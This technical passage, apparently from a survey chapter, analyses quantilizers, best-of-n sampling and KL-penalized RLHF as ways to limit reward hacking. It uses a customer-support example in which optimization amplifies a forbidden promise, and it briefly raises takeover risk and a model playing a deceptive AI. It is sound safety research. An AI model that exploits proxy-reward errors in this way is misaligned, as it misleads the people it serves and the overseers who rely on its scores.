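Some cases reach the bound. Suppose an action has a cost of 1 and the highest proxy reward, and the human takes it 0.1% of the time while the imitator takes it 1.1% of the time. The 0.01-quantilizer then takes it every time. The bound also holds with equality in the parcel example. The rating overstates the promise's worth by 3.8 stars, so the staff's expected hidden cost is 0.0038 stars. The bound is then (0.0038 + 0.009 × 3.8)/0.05 = 0.76 stars, which is how much the optimized policy's ratings exceed its true worth.

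As with single bad events, using total variation overstates how much data the company needs. With a million candidate policies and a 1% risk of failure, as before, the company needs about 37 million demonstrated episodes to keep the bound at 0.2 for q = 0.01 if it uses total variation, and about 215,000 if it uses the squared Hellinger distance.

Both routes need a finite C. If costs are unbounded, an imitator that gives any nonzero probability to an act the human never performs can have an arbitrarily large expected cost, and so can a quantilizer built on it.

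### When the proxy misses benefits as well as costs

The cost bound assumes that the proxy errs only by overestimating how good actions are. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) works out what happens without that assumption.

He defines a **robust reward problem**, which consists of a set of actions, an explicit reward, a set of possible implicit rewards and a distribution of human demonstrations. True performance is the explicit reward plus the implicit one. In the notation used here, the explicit reward is r̂ and the implicit reward is V − r̂. The agent isn't given the implicit reward, but it is given that the human does reasonably well on it, with an average over the demonstrations of at least −k. This condition reflects the idea that a teacher may leave something out of the instructions but will then show it in practice. The goal is to find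 the policy with the best worst-case performance. Which policy this is depends on how large the implicit reward can be in each direction.

If the implicit reward is never positive, quantilizing gives the best guarantee. A q-quantilizer's true performance is at least its average proxy reward minus k/q. Carey extends the result to implicit rewards of up to some positive c, which lowers the guarantee by a further c(1−q)/q. But the best q may be 1, which is plain imitation. Moving from imitation to q = 0.01 raises the possible hidden loss from k to 100k, so the move improves the guarantee only if the average proxy reward rises by more than 99k. With k = 0.001, the required gain is 0.099. If the base is an imitator with ε = 0.01 and C = 1, its hidden loss could be 0.011, and the required gain is then 1.09, which is impossible for a proxy that runs from 0 to 1.

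If the implicit reward can't fall below −c but has no upper limit, either maximizing the proxy or imitating the human gives the best guarantee, depending on c and k. A quantilizer in between gives no better guarantee. It gives up ordinary actions that score low on the proxy, and those actions may have the hidden benefits.

If an action's harm and benefit are both unbounded, only exact imitation has any guarantee. Any other policy takes one action more often than the human does and another less often. An adversary can make the first enormously harmful and the second enormously beneficial, so that the two cancel on average for the human while the policy's average loss is as large as the adversary likes. Carey makes this argument against quantilizers and optimizers, but it applies equally to a trained imitator β, which never exactly matches the human distribution τ.

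This restates a weakness from Taylor's paper, reported in MIRI's notice, that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Everyday human choices may have large distant consequences, good and bad, that roughly cancel on average. A quantilizer could multiply the bad ones by up to 1/q and lose the good ones. Treating errors as one-sided seems a tolerable approximation for a bounded task like answering a customer, but it is much harder to defend for an autonomous system with wide effects on the world.

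### Mountain Car, Hopper and Video Pinball

LessWrong's reference page *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. However, Carey built quantilizers for three simulated tasks in which he deliberately made the proxy differ from the true score.

| Task | Human trajectories | Proxy reward | True score | What the maximizer learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
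| Mountain Car | 901 | Position to the right | Reaching the finish quickly | Staying on the right-hand hill |
| Hopper | 3,835 | Forward lean at the ankle | Time upright plus distance covered | Leaning forward and falling over |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Game score minus a penalty for a bumper trick | Trapping the ball between two bumpers |

To build his quantilizers, he sorted the recorded human games by proxy reward, kept the top fraction and trained a network to imitate only those. He compared the quantilizers with a network trained on all the games and with a reinforcement learner that maximized the proxy.

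The quantilizers beat the maximizer in all three tasks. Against plain imitation they did much less well. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 was substantially better than the imitator, and those with larger fractions improved on it little. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. (The paper's abstract claims that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks, which holds across the board only for the maximizer.)

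Theory would have predicted nearly the opposite order. Of the three, only Video Pinball has an implicit reward that is never positive, so the quantilizer has a guarantee only there. Carey names two sources of error that the theorems leave out. The quantilizer has only samples from the human distribution, and the trained network only approximates the ideal quantilizer.

Both errors were probably large. The top 1% of the recorded games was about 38 games in Hopper, 9 in Mountain Car and 4 in Video Pinball. In Video Pinball, lowering q produced no clear trend even in the proxy reward, so the selection barely affected what the network did. Hopper had the most data, and forward lean happened to correlate with good performance among the human players, so selecting for it picked out better games. The experiments used five training runs per setting and measured average scores, so they provide little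 evidence about rare disasters, which are the main reason to want a quantilizer.

Carey's procedure also reverses the order of the two steps analyzed above. If a designer filters the human data first and then imitates what remains, the bound becomes E_τ[c]/q + ε′C, where ε′ is the imitator's error on the filtered data. The error is no longer divided by q, but only a fraction q of the n demonstrations remains to learn from. For acts that the human never performs, the theorem by Foster and colleagues then gives a limit of 2 ln(|Π|/δ)/(qn), the same limit as imitating first and quantilizing afterwards, because the smaller dataset brings back the factor of 1/q.

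### How much there is to select from

More data would shrink these errors, but a very accurate predictor raises another problem. If the model is 99.9% sure which reply a staff member will send, all other replies together fill at most a tenth of the top 1%, so even a 0.01-quantilizer sends the predicted reply at least 90% of the time. The remaining 0.1% of probability might reflect real variation among the staff or quirks of the learning algorithm. In either case, a quantilizer could make those other replies up to a hundred times as likely.

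One answer is that people often fail to choose a plan only because they didn't think of it. A designer could recover this variation in what comes to mind by predicting what the person would do under slightly different conditions, such as seeing the same options in another order or having just thought of a random word. This seems reasonable in most cases. Varying the room's temperature, for example, is harmless unless the decision is whether to wear a jacket. At a support desk, differences among employees would supply some variation without changing the conditions. In each case, the designer is trusting a slightly different distribution from the one that produced the data.

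Another objection is that quantilizers add nothing to limiting the length of an AI's output, which researchers had already considered and found unsatisfactory as a safety measure. If the base distribution generates strategies from random bits, a strategy that takes n bits to describe turns up about once in 2ⁿ samples. A quantilizer with q somewhat below 2⁻ⁿ therefore does at least as well as the best n-bit strategy. Conversely, a list of about 2ⁿ random samples probably contains one from the top 2⁻ⁿ, and n bits are enough to specify which one. So, up to a constant, quantilizing at q is like optimizing with log2(1/q) bits of output.

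The equivalence is sound, but the conclusion depends on the base being random. Most random motor commands would only make a coffee-making robot twitch, so q would have to be tiny before the robot made any coffee, and the bits of selection would specify the entire plan. If people instead steer the robot with a joystick and succeed about half the time, a 0.25-quantilizer on their behavior uses two bits to choose among their attempts, and the rest of the plan comes from the people. At q = 0.01, the quantilizer uses 6.6 bits, or 4.6 nats, which is also the maximum KL divergence it can have from the base. If the base is an imitator, the quantilizer also uses those bits to select among the imitator's mistakes.

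### Rare feats and rare harms

Adam Jermyn, an AI safety researcher, has looked at quantilizers whose base is a generative model trained on human text. A designer could prompt the model to describe how a good person would do the task, draw about 1/q samples and return the best one, which makes best-of-n sampling a rough quantilizer. A single sample is about as safe and as capable as a random good person. It is very unlikely to take over the world, but equally unlikely to solve an open problem in quantum chemistry. To make a solution more likely, the designer has to make q small, which correspondingly raises the bound on the probability of a takeover.

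The risk depends on how rare the harm is compared with the feat. Suppose one sample in a million contains a real cure and one in a million contains something that scores just as well but does great harm. Any quantilizer strict enough to pick out the cures will choose the harm about half the time. If people would produce the harm only once in a billion samples, a quantilizer using a perfect imitator would choose it only about once in 1,000 times. An imitator that overestimated the harm's probability by about one in a million would bring the risk back to about half, and an error that small is far below anything that would show up in its training loss. In Jermyn's worrying example of such an error, a model asked for an extraordinarily able biologist might instead play a deceptive AI pretending to be one.

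Jermyn concluded that quantilizers don't make generative models much more useful for alignment. One reply is that quantilizers were meant only to be safer than outright optimization, in tasks where the base distribution is safe and moderate selection is enough. On that view, the trade-off between power and safety matters less than whether the model's training distribution is safe to begin with. Taylor's paper also proposes "targeted-impact" quantilization, which requires low impact only within a restricted domain, but Jermyn could not see where its improvement came from.

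A standard worry about agents that settle for good enough is that they might build a maximizer to do the job. MIRI's answer, which also depends on the base distribution, is that a quantilizer will avoid this if such delegation is very unlikely under that distribution. Support desk staff would presumably be very unlikely to delegate this way, but whether a model of them gives it a low enough probability has to be tested.

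### Repeated choices

When a quantilizer chooses each action separately, every choice multiplies the bound on expected harm by 1/q. Consider a two-round game in which the agent names a number between 0 and 1 each round and receives that number as its reward. The base distribution is uniform. A 0.125-quantilizer applied to each round separately always names two numbers above 0.875. If only such pairs cause harm, its expected harm is 64 times the base's. Applied once to the pair, the same quantilizer picks among all pairs that add up to at least 1.5, and its expected harm is at most 8 times the base's. Ten separate choices at q = 0.1 allow expected harm up to ten billion times the base's.

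Quantilizing a whole policy or conversation at once keeps the factor at 1/q, but it leaves only log2(1/q) bits of selection for the entire episode. Quantilizing each choice separately would be acceptable if costs added up over rounds, because the total could then rise at most 1/q-fold. Taylor illustrates the risk of this assumption with a trading program that buys or sells one share every minute. Unknown to its designers, another computer records each trade as a bit and, after a million trades, runs the record as a program. A policy could spell out a dangerous program without making any single trade more than twice as likely as it is under random trading. Quantilizing each trade separately wouldn't produce that sequence, but a check that only adds up the costs of individual trades wouldn't rule it out.

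Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, has worked out a version for finite Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves among a limited number of states and its next state depends only on the current state and action. She assumes that the hidden cost is a sum of penalties attached to states. Her policy maximizes

E_π[r̂] − η·max_s Z_π(s)/Z_β(s),

where Z(s) is the discounted share of time that a policy spends in state s, and η is the weight on the hidden cost. If η is the average amount by which the proxy overstates true utility under the base policy, the result is a lower bound on true utility. The cap now applies to the time spent in each state instead of to whole histories, so it doesn't grow exponentially with the number of steps. Kosoy also proved that a computer can find such a policy in polynomial time, and that with the usual geometric discounting the policy only needs to look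 at the current state. Unlike an ordinary optimal policy, it generally has to act at random.

Her solution works where the states capture everything that matters. In the trading example, a state would have to include the whole record of trades, so the number of states would be astronomical. With a learned base, the calculation also requires the share of time the imitator spends in each state and its average hidden cost there. Good predictions of single actions don't determine either quantity, particularly in states the human rarely reached.

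### Restricting the class of costs

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, pointed out that there is in general no efficient way to find a policy that satisfies the conservative cost constraint for every possible cost function. There is also no obvious way to train one, because the designer can't observe the costs. Taylor answered that when q isn't too small, the system can draw a batch of samples and score them. Christiano was thinking of cases where 1/q samples would be too many, so the system has to search for good actions instead.

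Christiano suggested protecting only against cost functions that are efficient to compute and possible to learn. The designer would train two models against each other. One would propose actions, and the other would look for a learnable cost function that assigns those actions a much higher cost than actions from the base distribution. He noted that this resembles existing methods of apprenticeship learning, in which a system infers a reward from demonstrations.

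If the cost were restricted to a chosen class of functions, the bound would also need only the largest difference in average cost between human and imitator over that class, instead of the total variation ε. A company could estimate that difference from its logs if the class is small enough relative to the data, but it could never do so for every conceivable cost. But the guarantee would not cover a harm that no function in the class measures.

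## Best-of-n sampling from an imitator

In best-of-n sampling, the support desk draws n replies to the same message from the imitator, scores each with the reward model and sends the highest-scoring one. Unlike exact quantilization, this doesn't require the company to find the score that marks off the top fraction of the imitator's replies. It also takes no further training of the imitator, and n is the only setting. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, cite several comparisons in which best-of-n sampling outperformed KL-penalized reinforcement learning at the same KL divergence.

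### A cap of n and a bound on KL

Best-of-n can only return a reply that it drew. Each draw falls in a set of replies A with probability β(A), so

π(A) ≤ 1 − (1 − β(A))ⁿ ≤ n·β(A).

Best-of-n therefore has a likelihood-ratio cap of n, whatever the reward model prefers.

Beirami and colleagues also derive the exact distribution, assuming that no two replies have the same score. Let F(y) be the probability that a reply from the imitator scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. All n draws score no higher than y with probability F(y)ⁿ, so

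π(y) = F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ.

Many papers give the KL divergence of this policy from the imitator as ln n − (n−1)/n. The formula would be exact if every single reply had a vanishingly small probability. Each reply would then correspond to one percentile u on the imitator's scale of scores, running from 0 to 1. The highest of n random percentiles has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, and averaging the logarithm of that density gives

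∫₀¹ n·uⁿ⁻¹ · ln(n·uⁿ⁻¹) du = ln n − (n−1)/n.

Real replies have positive probability, so each one occupies an interval of percentiles. Mapping percentiles to replies merges the outcomes within each interval. Merging outcomes can't increase a KL divergence, so the formula is only an upper bound, as Beirami and colleagues prove.

For n = 1,000 the bound is 6.9 − 1.0 = 5.9 nats, but the actual divergence can be far smaller. If the imitator has only two equally likely replies, the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is. The bound exceeds the actual divergence by at most 2n(n−1)δ, where δ is the probability of the imitator's most likely reply. At n = 1,000 that is about 0.002 nats if no reply has a probability above one in a billion. Long replies may meet this condition, but a support desk's short stock answers won't.

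A KL limit of 5.9 nats alone would allow a one-in-a-million act up to 48% of the time, whereas the cap on how much best-of-n can multiply an act's probability limits it to 0.1%. A developer who reports only the KL divergence of best-of-n leaves out this much tighter bound.

A 0.001-quantilizer has the same cap as best-of-1,000, but it always picks from the top 0.1% of the imitator's replies. With best-of-1,000, there is about a 37% chance that none of the 1,000 draws lands in that top 0.1%. Best-of-n is therefore more convenient but gets slightly less proxy reward.

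Like other caps, this one multiplies over repeated choices. If the best of 20 replies is chosen at each of five turns, the cap for the whole conversation is 20^5, or 3.2 million.

### Replies that only the imitator would give

Best-of-1,000 sampling can make a rare unhuman reply nearly 1,000 times as likely, but only if the reward model ranks it above practically everything else. Best-of-n multiplies the probability of a rare reply at reward quantile u by about n·uⁿ⁻¹. With n = 1,000, a reply at the 99.9th percentile becomes 368 times as likely, but one at the 99th percentile becomes about 23 times less likely. The break-even point is at the 99.3rd percentile.

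Selection therefore removes most of the imitator's odd replies but makes the ones that the reward model rates as outstanding more common. Best-of-n can be safer than the imitator if the reward model reliably gives unhuman replies low scores, but it is likely to select any unhuman replies that the reward model wrongly scores high.

In the parcel example, where customers rate the forbidden promise highest, best-of-n sends the promise whenever it appears among the draws.

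| n | Promise rate, drawing from the staff | Promise rate, drawing from the imitator | True worth in stars (imitator) | Actual KL from the imitator | KL formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 3.57 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 2.0% | 18% | 3.13 | 0.37 | 2.05 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63% | 1.95 | 2.27 | 3.62 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 99.996% | 1.00 | 4.60 | 5.91 |

At n = 20, the promise is about nine times as common as it would be if the company could draw replies from the staff, so almost all of the imitator's tenfold error remains. At n = 1,000, the reward's error alone would lead to the promise in most chats, even if the imitation were perfect.

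### Good replies that the imitator rarely gives

The imitator can also give a good reply too little probability, and selection can't choose a reply that isn't among the draws. Suppose the staff offer to reroute a late parcel in 5% of chats and the imitator does so in 1 chat out of 10,000. Even with a perfect reward model, best-of-20 would offer it only 0.2% of the time and best-of-1,000 only 9.5% of the time. Drawing 10,000 replies would raise this to 63%, but selection could then make any other reply up to 10,000 times as likely as under the imitator.

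Researchers call the relevant property of the imitator its coverage. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure it relative to some comparison policy π\* that does well on the true utility. Their coefficient is the average likelihood ratio

C = E_π\*[π\*(y)/β(y)].

A coefficient C of 1 means the imitator matches the comparison policy, and a high value means poor coverage. If the comparison policy gives all its probability to a reply that the imitator produces once in 500 draws, C is 500.

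Coverage does not measure whether the imitator adds behavior that humans avoid. With the staff as the comparison policy, the parcel example has a nearly perfect coefficient of 1.008, even though the imitator makes the harmful promise ten times too often. Giving some probability to almost everything improves coverage, but it also causes safety problems under a KL cap.

### Why a low loss need not mean good coverage

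Next-token training minimizes cross-entropy, the average loss on human text, and therefore KL(τ||β). *The Coverage Principle* compares this average with a finer measure, the coverage profile:

Cov_n = the probability that a human reply y has τ(y)/β(y) ≥ n.

The coverage profile at n is the share of human replies that are at least n times less likely under the imitator than under the human distribution. It measures the tail of the ratio between the two probabilities, whereas the loss, KL(τ||β), measures only the mean of that ratio's logarithm. When the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no errors, best-of-n falls short of a comparison policy by roughly the comparison policy's own coverage profile at n.

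An imitator with a low average loss can still badly underestimate the probability of rare replies. Suppose 1% of the staff's replies contain an unusual fix for a hard case. A polished model matches the staff except that it offers the fix only once in 100,000 chats. A noisy model gives 10% of its probability to things no employee would write and otherwise matches the staff. The polished model has the lower KL(τ||β), at 0.06 nats against 0.11, and hence the lower loss. But with 1,000 draws and a perfect reward model, the polished model produces the fix only 1% of the time, while the noisy model almost always does. If the reward model is imperfect, however, the noisy model also gives it many more replies to choose from that no employee would write.

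*The Coverage Principle* reports this mismatch between KL divergence and coverage in models trained on a graph reasoning task. KL divergence improved steadily during training, while coverage sometimes got worse. For small n, the two measures predicted best-of-n success about equally well, but for large n, coverage was the better predictor. The checkpoint with the lowest loss could therefore be the wrong one to choose.

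A designer can't compute coverage directly, because τ is unknown. The paper instead proposes a tournament between checkpoints. For each checkpoint and each rival, it counts the held-out human replies to which the rival gives at least n times as much probability as the checkpoint does. It then picks the checkpoint whose highest count against any rival is lowest. In the same experiment, this procedure chose better models for best-of-n than selecting by loss did.

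KL does put some limit on how bad coverage can be. For n of at least e (about 2.7),

Cov_n ≤ KL(τ||β) / (ln n − 1).

The bound is often too loose to use. For the earlier imitator, which is 2.56 nats from its human data over 256 tokens, the bound at n = 1,000 allows 43% of human replies to be a thousand times too rare in the imitator's output. Lowering that share to 10% would take more than 300 billion draws.

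Coverage is usually better than this. If the staff do something once in 10,000 chats and it never appears in the training log, an imitator that copies observed frequencies gives it zero probability. KL(τ||β) is then infinite, but coverage suffers by only 0.01%. The paper's main theorem generalizes this example. If the set of candidate models contains the human distribution, next-token training achieves good coverage from an amount of data that need not grow with the length of the reply. In the graph experiments, too, KL divergence at the end of training was proportional to sequence length, while coverage didn't depend on length.

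This supports the usefulness of optimizing an imitator but offers little assurance of safety, because the coverage profile misses the same problems as the training loss.

### Errors in the reward model

So far the reward model has either been perfect or had one convenient flaw. Huang and colleagues analyze the general case. Let ε be the root-mean-square difference between proxy reward and true utility on replies drawn from the imitator. The cap then limits how much the errors can matter under best-of-n. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

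E_π|r̂ − V| = E_β[(π/β)·|r̂ − V|] ≤ √(E_π[π/β]) · ε ≤ √n · ε.

On a scale from 0 to 1, a typical error of 0.01 can grow to an average of 0.1 at n = 100 and 0.32 at n = 1,000.

Huang and colleagues combine this with the benefit of more draws. With rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and a logarithmic factor, the shortfall in true utility relative to the comparison policy is at most about

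C/n + √n · ε,

provided that n is large enough relative to C. More draws make it likelier that a good reply is in the batch, which shrinks the term C/n. They also reach further into the tail, where the reward model has seen few examples. The paper proves that the growing term is real: for any given n there are cases in which best-of-n loses about √n · ε.

Even with the ideal n, the guaranteed shortfall falls only in proportion to ε^(2/3), so a reward model 1,000 times as accurate improves the guarantee 100-fold. The best shortfall any method can achieve is about √C · ε, which would improve 1,000-fold with the same gain in accuracy. This floor exists because ε averages over the imitator's replies. If the imitator gives a reply only once in C draws, the reward model can misjudge it by √C · ε without exceeding the stated average error, and no selection method can detect the mistake. Best-of-n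 comes close to the floor when the comparison policy satisfies a likelihood-ratio cap relative to the imitator, but such caps can be exponentially larger than C.

To reach the floor in general, Huang and colleagues replace best-of-n with a rejection-sampling procedure that penalizes chi-squared divergence from the imitator, which is related to the Rényi divergence of order 2. Its guarantee doesn't get worse as n grows. They compared the two methods on Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, with up to 8,192 draws per question. On a set of elementary math problems, best-of-n with the weakest reward model cut accuracy by 5.6% relative to the plain model, while rejection sampling raised it by 0.9%, which was not statistically significant. With the largest reward model, best-of-n gained 13.1% and rejection sampling 12.4%. Many of the differences across tasks were within the margin of error. Huang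 and colleagues suspect this is because the answers were either right or wrong, in which case the two ways of measuring coverage agree and best-of-n should do well.

All these results concern the imitator and the reward, and they would also hold for a base model that did not resemble any human. The imitator's own error therefore has to be included separately, through β.

### Softer selection

Best-of-n always picks the reply with the highest score, even if its lead is small. Soft best-of-n draws n replies and picks one with probability proportional to exp(r̂/λ). As λ goes to zero, this becomes ordinary best-of-n, and as λ goes to infinity, it becomes plain imitation. As n grows with λ fixed, the policy approaches the one that maximizes average proxy reward minus λ times KL(π||β).

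Softening also tightens the cap. If proxy rewards lie between 0 and R, a reply's weight can be at most E = exp(R/λ) times that of its competitors, which gives

π(y)/β(y) ≤ n·E/(E + n − 1).

With n = 1,000, R = 1 and λ = 0.25, the cap is 52 instead of 1,000. In the parcel example, soft best-of-20 with λ at one star per nat makes the forbidden promise in 2.9% of chats, compared with 18% for ordinary best-of-20. But it also lowers the average rating from 3.82 to 3.64 stars.

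Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, bound both the KL divergence of soft best-of-n and its regret in true utility relative to the best possible policy. They allow the proxy to differ from the true utility and measure its error by

λ · ln E_β[exp((V − r̂)²/λ)].

For large λ, this is close to the ordinary mean squared error. As λ shrinks, it approaches the largest squared error on any reply the imitator could give, so a single badly misjudged reply dominates, however rare it is. This fits the intuition that hard selection is more exposed to rare errors. Aminian and colleagues identify conditions under which soft best-of-n has the lower regret bound, and they report from theory and experiments that softening helps most when the proxy is poor. A lower upper bound doesn't prove lower regret, so their case also depends on the experiments.

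In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) study how true utility changes as selection gets stronger. They define reward hacking as a fall in true utility while proxy reward and KL divergence keep rising, a pattern already seen in experiments on overoptimization. By their theorem, average true utility either rises throughout, falls throughout, rises and then falls, or falls and then rises. They apply the theorem to best-of-n and several related methods.

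The theorem is stated for any bounded, non-negative true reward, which is too broad. Suppose true utility is 1 for replies between the 50th and 90th percentiles of proxy reward and for those in the top 1%, and 0 for all others. Under best-of-n, average true utility starts at 0.41, rises to 0.63 at n = 3, falls to 0.29 at n = 25 and reaches 0.99 at n = 500. The four courses cover best-of-n when true utility changes direction at most once as proxy reward rises. If it changes direction more than once, a company that sees average true utility decline can't be sure it has passed the best value of n.

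Khalaf and colleagues also introduce Best-of-Poisson, which runs best-of-n with n set to one plus a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ. On the percentile scale, its density is (μu + 1)·exp(μ(u − 1)), which reaches its maximum of μ + 1 at u = 1. The likelihood ratio is therefore capped at μ + 1, the average number of draws.

Best-of-Poisson is useful because it nearly reproduces the ideal KL-penalized policy. Exact sampling from that policy would require a sum over every possible continuation of a text. Assuming rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, Khalaf and colleagues found that when the two policies had the same average proxy reward, the KL divergence of Best-of-Poisson was at most 0.007 nats higher. A company could use it to try out different penalties without training a new model for each.

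They propose an algorithm called HedgeTune for choosing the setting. It uses a sample of replies with both proxy and true scores to search for the setting at which average true utility peaks, which they call the hacking threshold. In their demonstration, it found the threshold for best-of-n and Best-of-Poisson. For soft best-of-n, it tunes λ with n fixed, and if n is too small to reach the peak at any λ, it returns the best attainable result. They report that tuned methods significantly outperformed standard best-of-n with little extra computation.

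HedgeTune needs true scores, which at a support desk would mean careful expert review. It also optimizes an average over the sampled replies. If the imitator produces a harmful reply once in a million draws, a sample of 10,000 has a 99% chance of containing none. HedgeTune could then select a large n that makes the harm a thousand times as likely.

### Selection compared with training and prompting

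A company can also optimize its system by retraining the model or rewriting the prompt. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares these two approaches with selection. The paper contains mathematical arguments and a small worked example but no new experiments on language models.

A method that stays closer to the base model can exploit the reward's errors more than one that moves further away. Wahi gives an example with three equally likely outputs, one of which the proxy overrates. One set of policies reaches 0.280 nats from the base but moves away from the overrated output, so the proxy never overstates true reward by more than 0.33. Another reaches only 0.013 nats but moves toward that output, and the overstatement rises to 0.40. If every policy available through prompting is also available through training, the largest possible overstatement is at least as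 large with training as with prompting, but training won't necessarily find the exploit sooner.

The worked example has five outputs. Idealized training can shift probability freely among them, while idealized prompting can shift it only along one fixed direction and by a limited amount. The base model's true reward is 0.31.

| Method | Proxy overrates rare outputs | Proxy overrates the commonest output |
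|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | Rises to 0.68, then falls toward 0.10 | Falls from the start |
| Idealized training | Rises to 0.67, then falls to 0.40 | Falls from the start |
| Idealized prompting | Ends at 0.60 | Ends at 0.04 |

The restricted prompt was the safest method against rare errors, but it offered no protection when the error was already common. A likelihood-ratio cap has the same weakness. The most common output has a base probability of 0.5, so doubling that probability makes the system produce nothing else. If an imitator already makes a mistake often, no cap that permits useful optimization will limit that mistake.

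Wahi concludes that none of the three methods is always the safest. The example can't show how often real systems behave like either column, because its prompting and training are mathematical stand-ins. Wahi cites an earlier report of a real prompt change that raised a model judge's pass rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%, mostly through vocabulary the judge favored, while the system's precision at identifying defects didn't change.

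In practice companies combine these methods, but the best-of-n guarantees hold only relative to the model being sampled. Wahi makes this point about the KL bound, and it also holds for the cap. If a company tunes the prompt and then takes the best of 20 replies, each reply is at most 20 times as likely as it was under the model with the tuned prompt. But that prompt may already have made a forbidden promise 100 times as common as it was under the original imitator.

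Training on the selected replies creates a similar problem. According to Beirami and colleagues, the developers of Llama 2 fine-tuned their model on best-of-n outputs. This avoids drawing n replies for every message, but the new model imitates the best-of-n policy with errors of its own. It can give probability to replies that best-of-n would never return, so the cap of n no longer holds.

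## KL-penalized reinforcement learning from human feedback

Best-of-n sampling requires n drafts for every message. Reinforcement learning instead changes the model's weights, so a single draft comes from the optimized policy. Language model developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a penalty on KL divergence keeps the policy close to the imitator.

### From demonstrations to a penalized reward

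The support desk would go through four steps.

1. It trains the imitator β on the staff's replies. Developers call this supervised fine-tuning. Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF*, point out that it is equivalent to behavior cloning, so it reduces KL(τ||β).
2. It draws pairs of replies to the same message, typically from β itself, and asks people which reply is better.
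3. It trains a reward model r̂ to predict these choices, usually on the Bradley–Terry assumption that the chance of one reply beating another is 1/(1 + e^(−D)), where D is its lead in score. A lead of one point should win 73% of comparisons.
4. It adjusts the imitator by reinforcement learning to maximize E_π[r̂] − λ·KL(π||β).

According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), implementations usually add the reward model's score at the end of the reply and subtract an estimated KL penalty of λ·log(π/β) at every token. On average, these penalties add up to λ times the KL divergence of the whole reply.

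Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain why the reward alone is an inadequate objective. Without the KL penalty, the best policy gives all its probability to the highest-scoring text, even if the reward is perfect. They cite reduced fluency and diversity in translation, summarization, dialogue and other tasks as evidence that this happens in real training.

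### The best policy under the penalty

The penalized objective has an exact solution. Define

π_λ(y) = β(y)·exp(r̂(y)/λ) / Z, with Z = E_β[exp(r̂/λ)].

The constant Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms gives r̂ = λ·log(π_λ/β) + λ·ln Z, and substituting this into the objective gives

E_π[r̂] − λ·KL(π||β) = λ·ln Z − λ·KL(π||π_λ).

The first term on the right doesn't depend on π. The second is zero when π equals π_λ and negative otherwise, so π_λ is the unique best policy.

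In the parcel example, customers rate the forbidden promise 1.2 stars higher than the honest explanation. With λ at one star per nat, this difference multiplies the odds of the promise by e^1.2, or 3.3, which raises its probability from 1% to the 3.2% given earlier. At that probability, both replies earn 3.62 stars after the penalty, so moving probability between them doesn't improve the penalized rating.

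Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayesian updating. The imitator is the prior, exp(r̂/λ) is the strength of the evidence the reward supplies for each reply, and π_λ is the posterior. On this view, a designer has two separate jobs, choosing the target distribution and getting a network to approximate it. The target need not come from a numerical reward. To stop a chatbot from cursing, a designer could set the probability of every text with a curse word to zero and scale up the rest.

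In the Bayesian reading, a smaller λ means greater confidence in the reward model. Halving λ squares exp(r̂/λ), as if the designer had observed the same evidence twice, even though there is no new information about what people want. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account gives limited guidance on choosing such settings. It also doesn't explain the observation that average reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of KL during training.

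### How the two errors multiply

Dividing the solution by the human distribution gives

π_λ/τ = (β/τ) × exp(r̂/λ)/Z.

With λ at one star per nat, the promise is about 32 times as common as it is among the staff. This is the product of the imitator's error ratio, 10, and the reward's tilt, 3.24.

| λ in stars per nat | Promise rate, starting from the imitator | Promise rate, starting from the staff | True worth in stars (imitator) |
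|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | 0.33% | 3.52 |
| 0.5 | 10% | 1.1% | 3.34 |
| 0.25 | 55% | 11% | 2.17 |
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 99.4% | 1.00 |

In every row, the imitator's error multiplies the odds of the promise by about ten, and no choice of λ removes it. More generally, the tilt preserves the base model's probability ratio between any two replies with equal rewards. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) uses this property to explain why ideal reinforcement learning preserves variety among correct answers. For the support desk, when the reward model gives a human reply and an unhuman one the same reward, the optimized policy keeps the imitator's error about their relative frequency.

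The reward's error also multiplies the odds. If the company could start from the staff themselves and tilt by true worth, with the same λ of 1, the odds of the promise would be about 1 to 13,000. The actual policy's odds are about 450 times higher, because the imitator's error multiplies them by 10 and the ratings' error by 45. Lowering λ to 0.5 leaves the imitator's factor at 10 but raises the ratings' factor to about 2,000.

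The identity for KL(π||τ) given earlier puts this in units of reward:

E_π[r̂] − λ·KL(π||β) = E_π[r̂ + λ·log(β/τ)] − λ·KL(π||τ).

Penalizing divergence from a flawed imitator is therefore equivalent to penalizing divergence from the real staff and adding a bonus of λ·log(β/τ) to the reward for every reply that the imitator makes too often. With λ at 1, the promise gets a bonus of 2.3 stars on top of its inflated rating.

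### A cap from bounded rewards

If the proxy reward always lies between 0 and R, then Z is at least 1, and

π_λ(y)/β(y) ≤ exp(R/λ).

So the exact solution satisfies a likelihood-ratio cap, although the penalty is only on an average. With R = 1 and λ = 0.1, the cap is e^10, or about 22,000. An act that the imitator performs once in a million episodes could then occur in at most 2.2% of them. A bare KL budget of 10 nats, which this policy also meets, would allow 76%. (With an unbounded reward there is no such cap, and heavy-tailed errors become a danger in their own right.)

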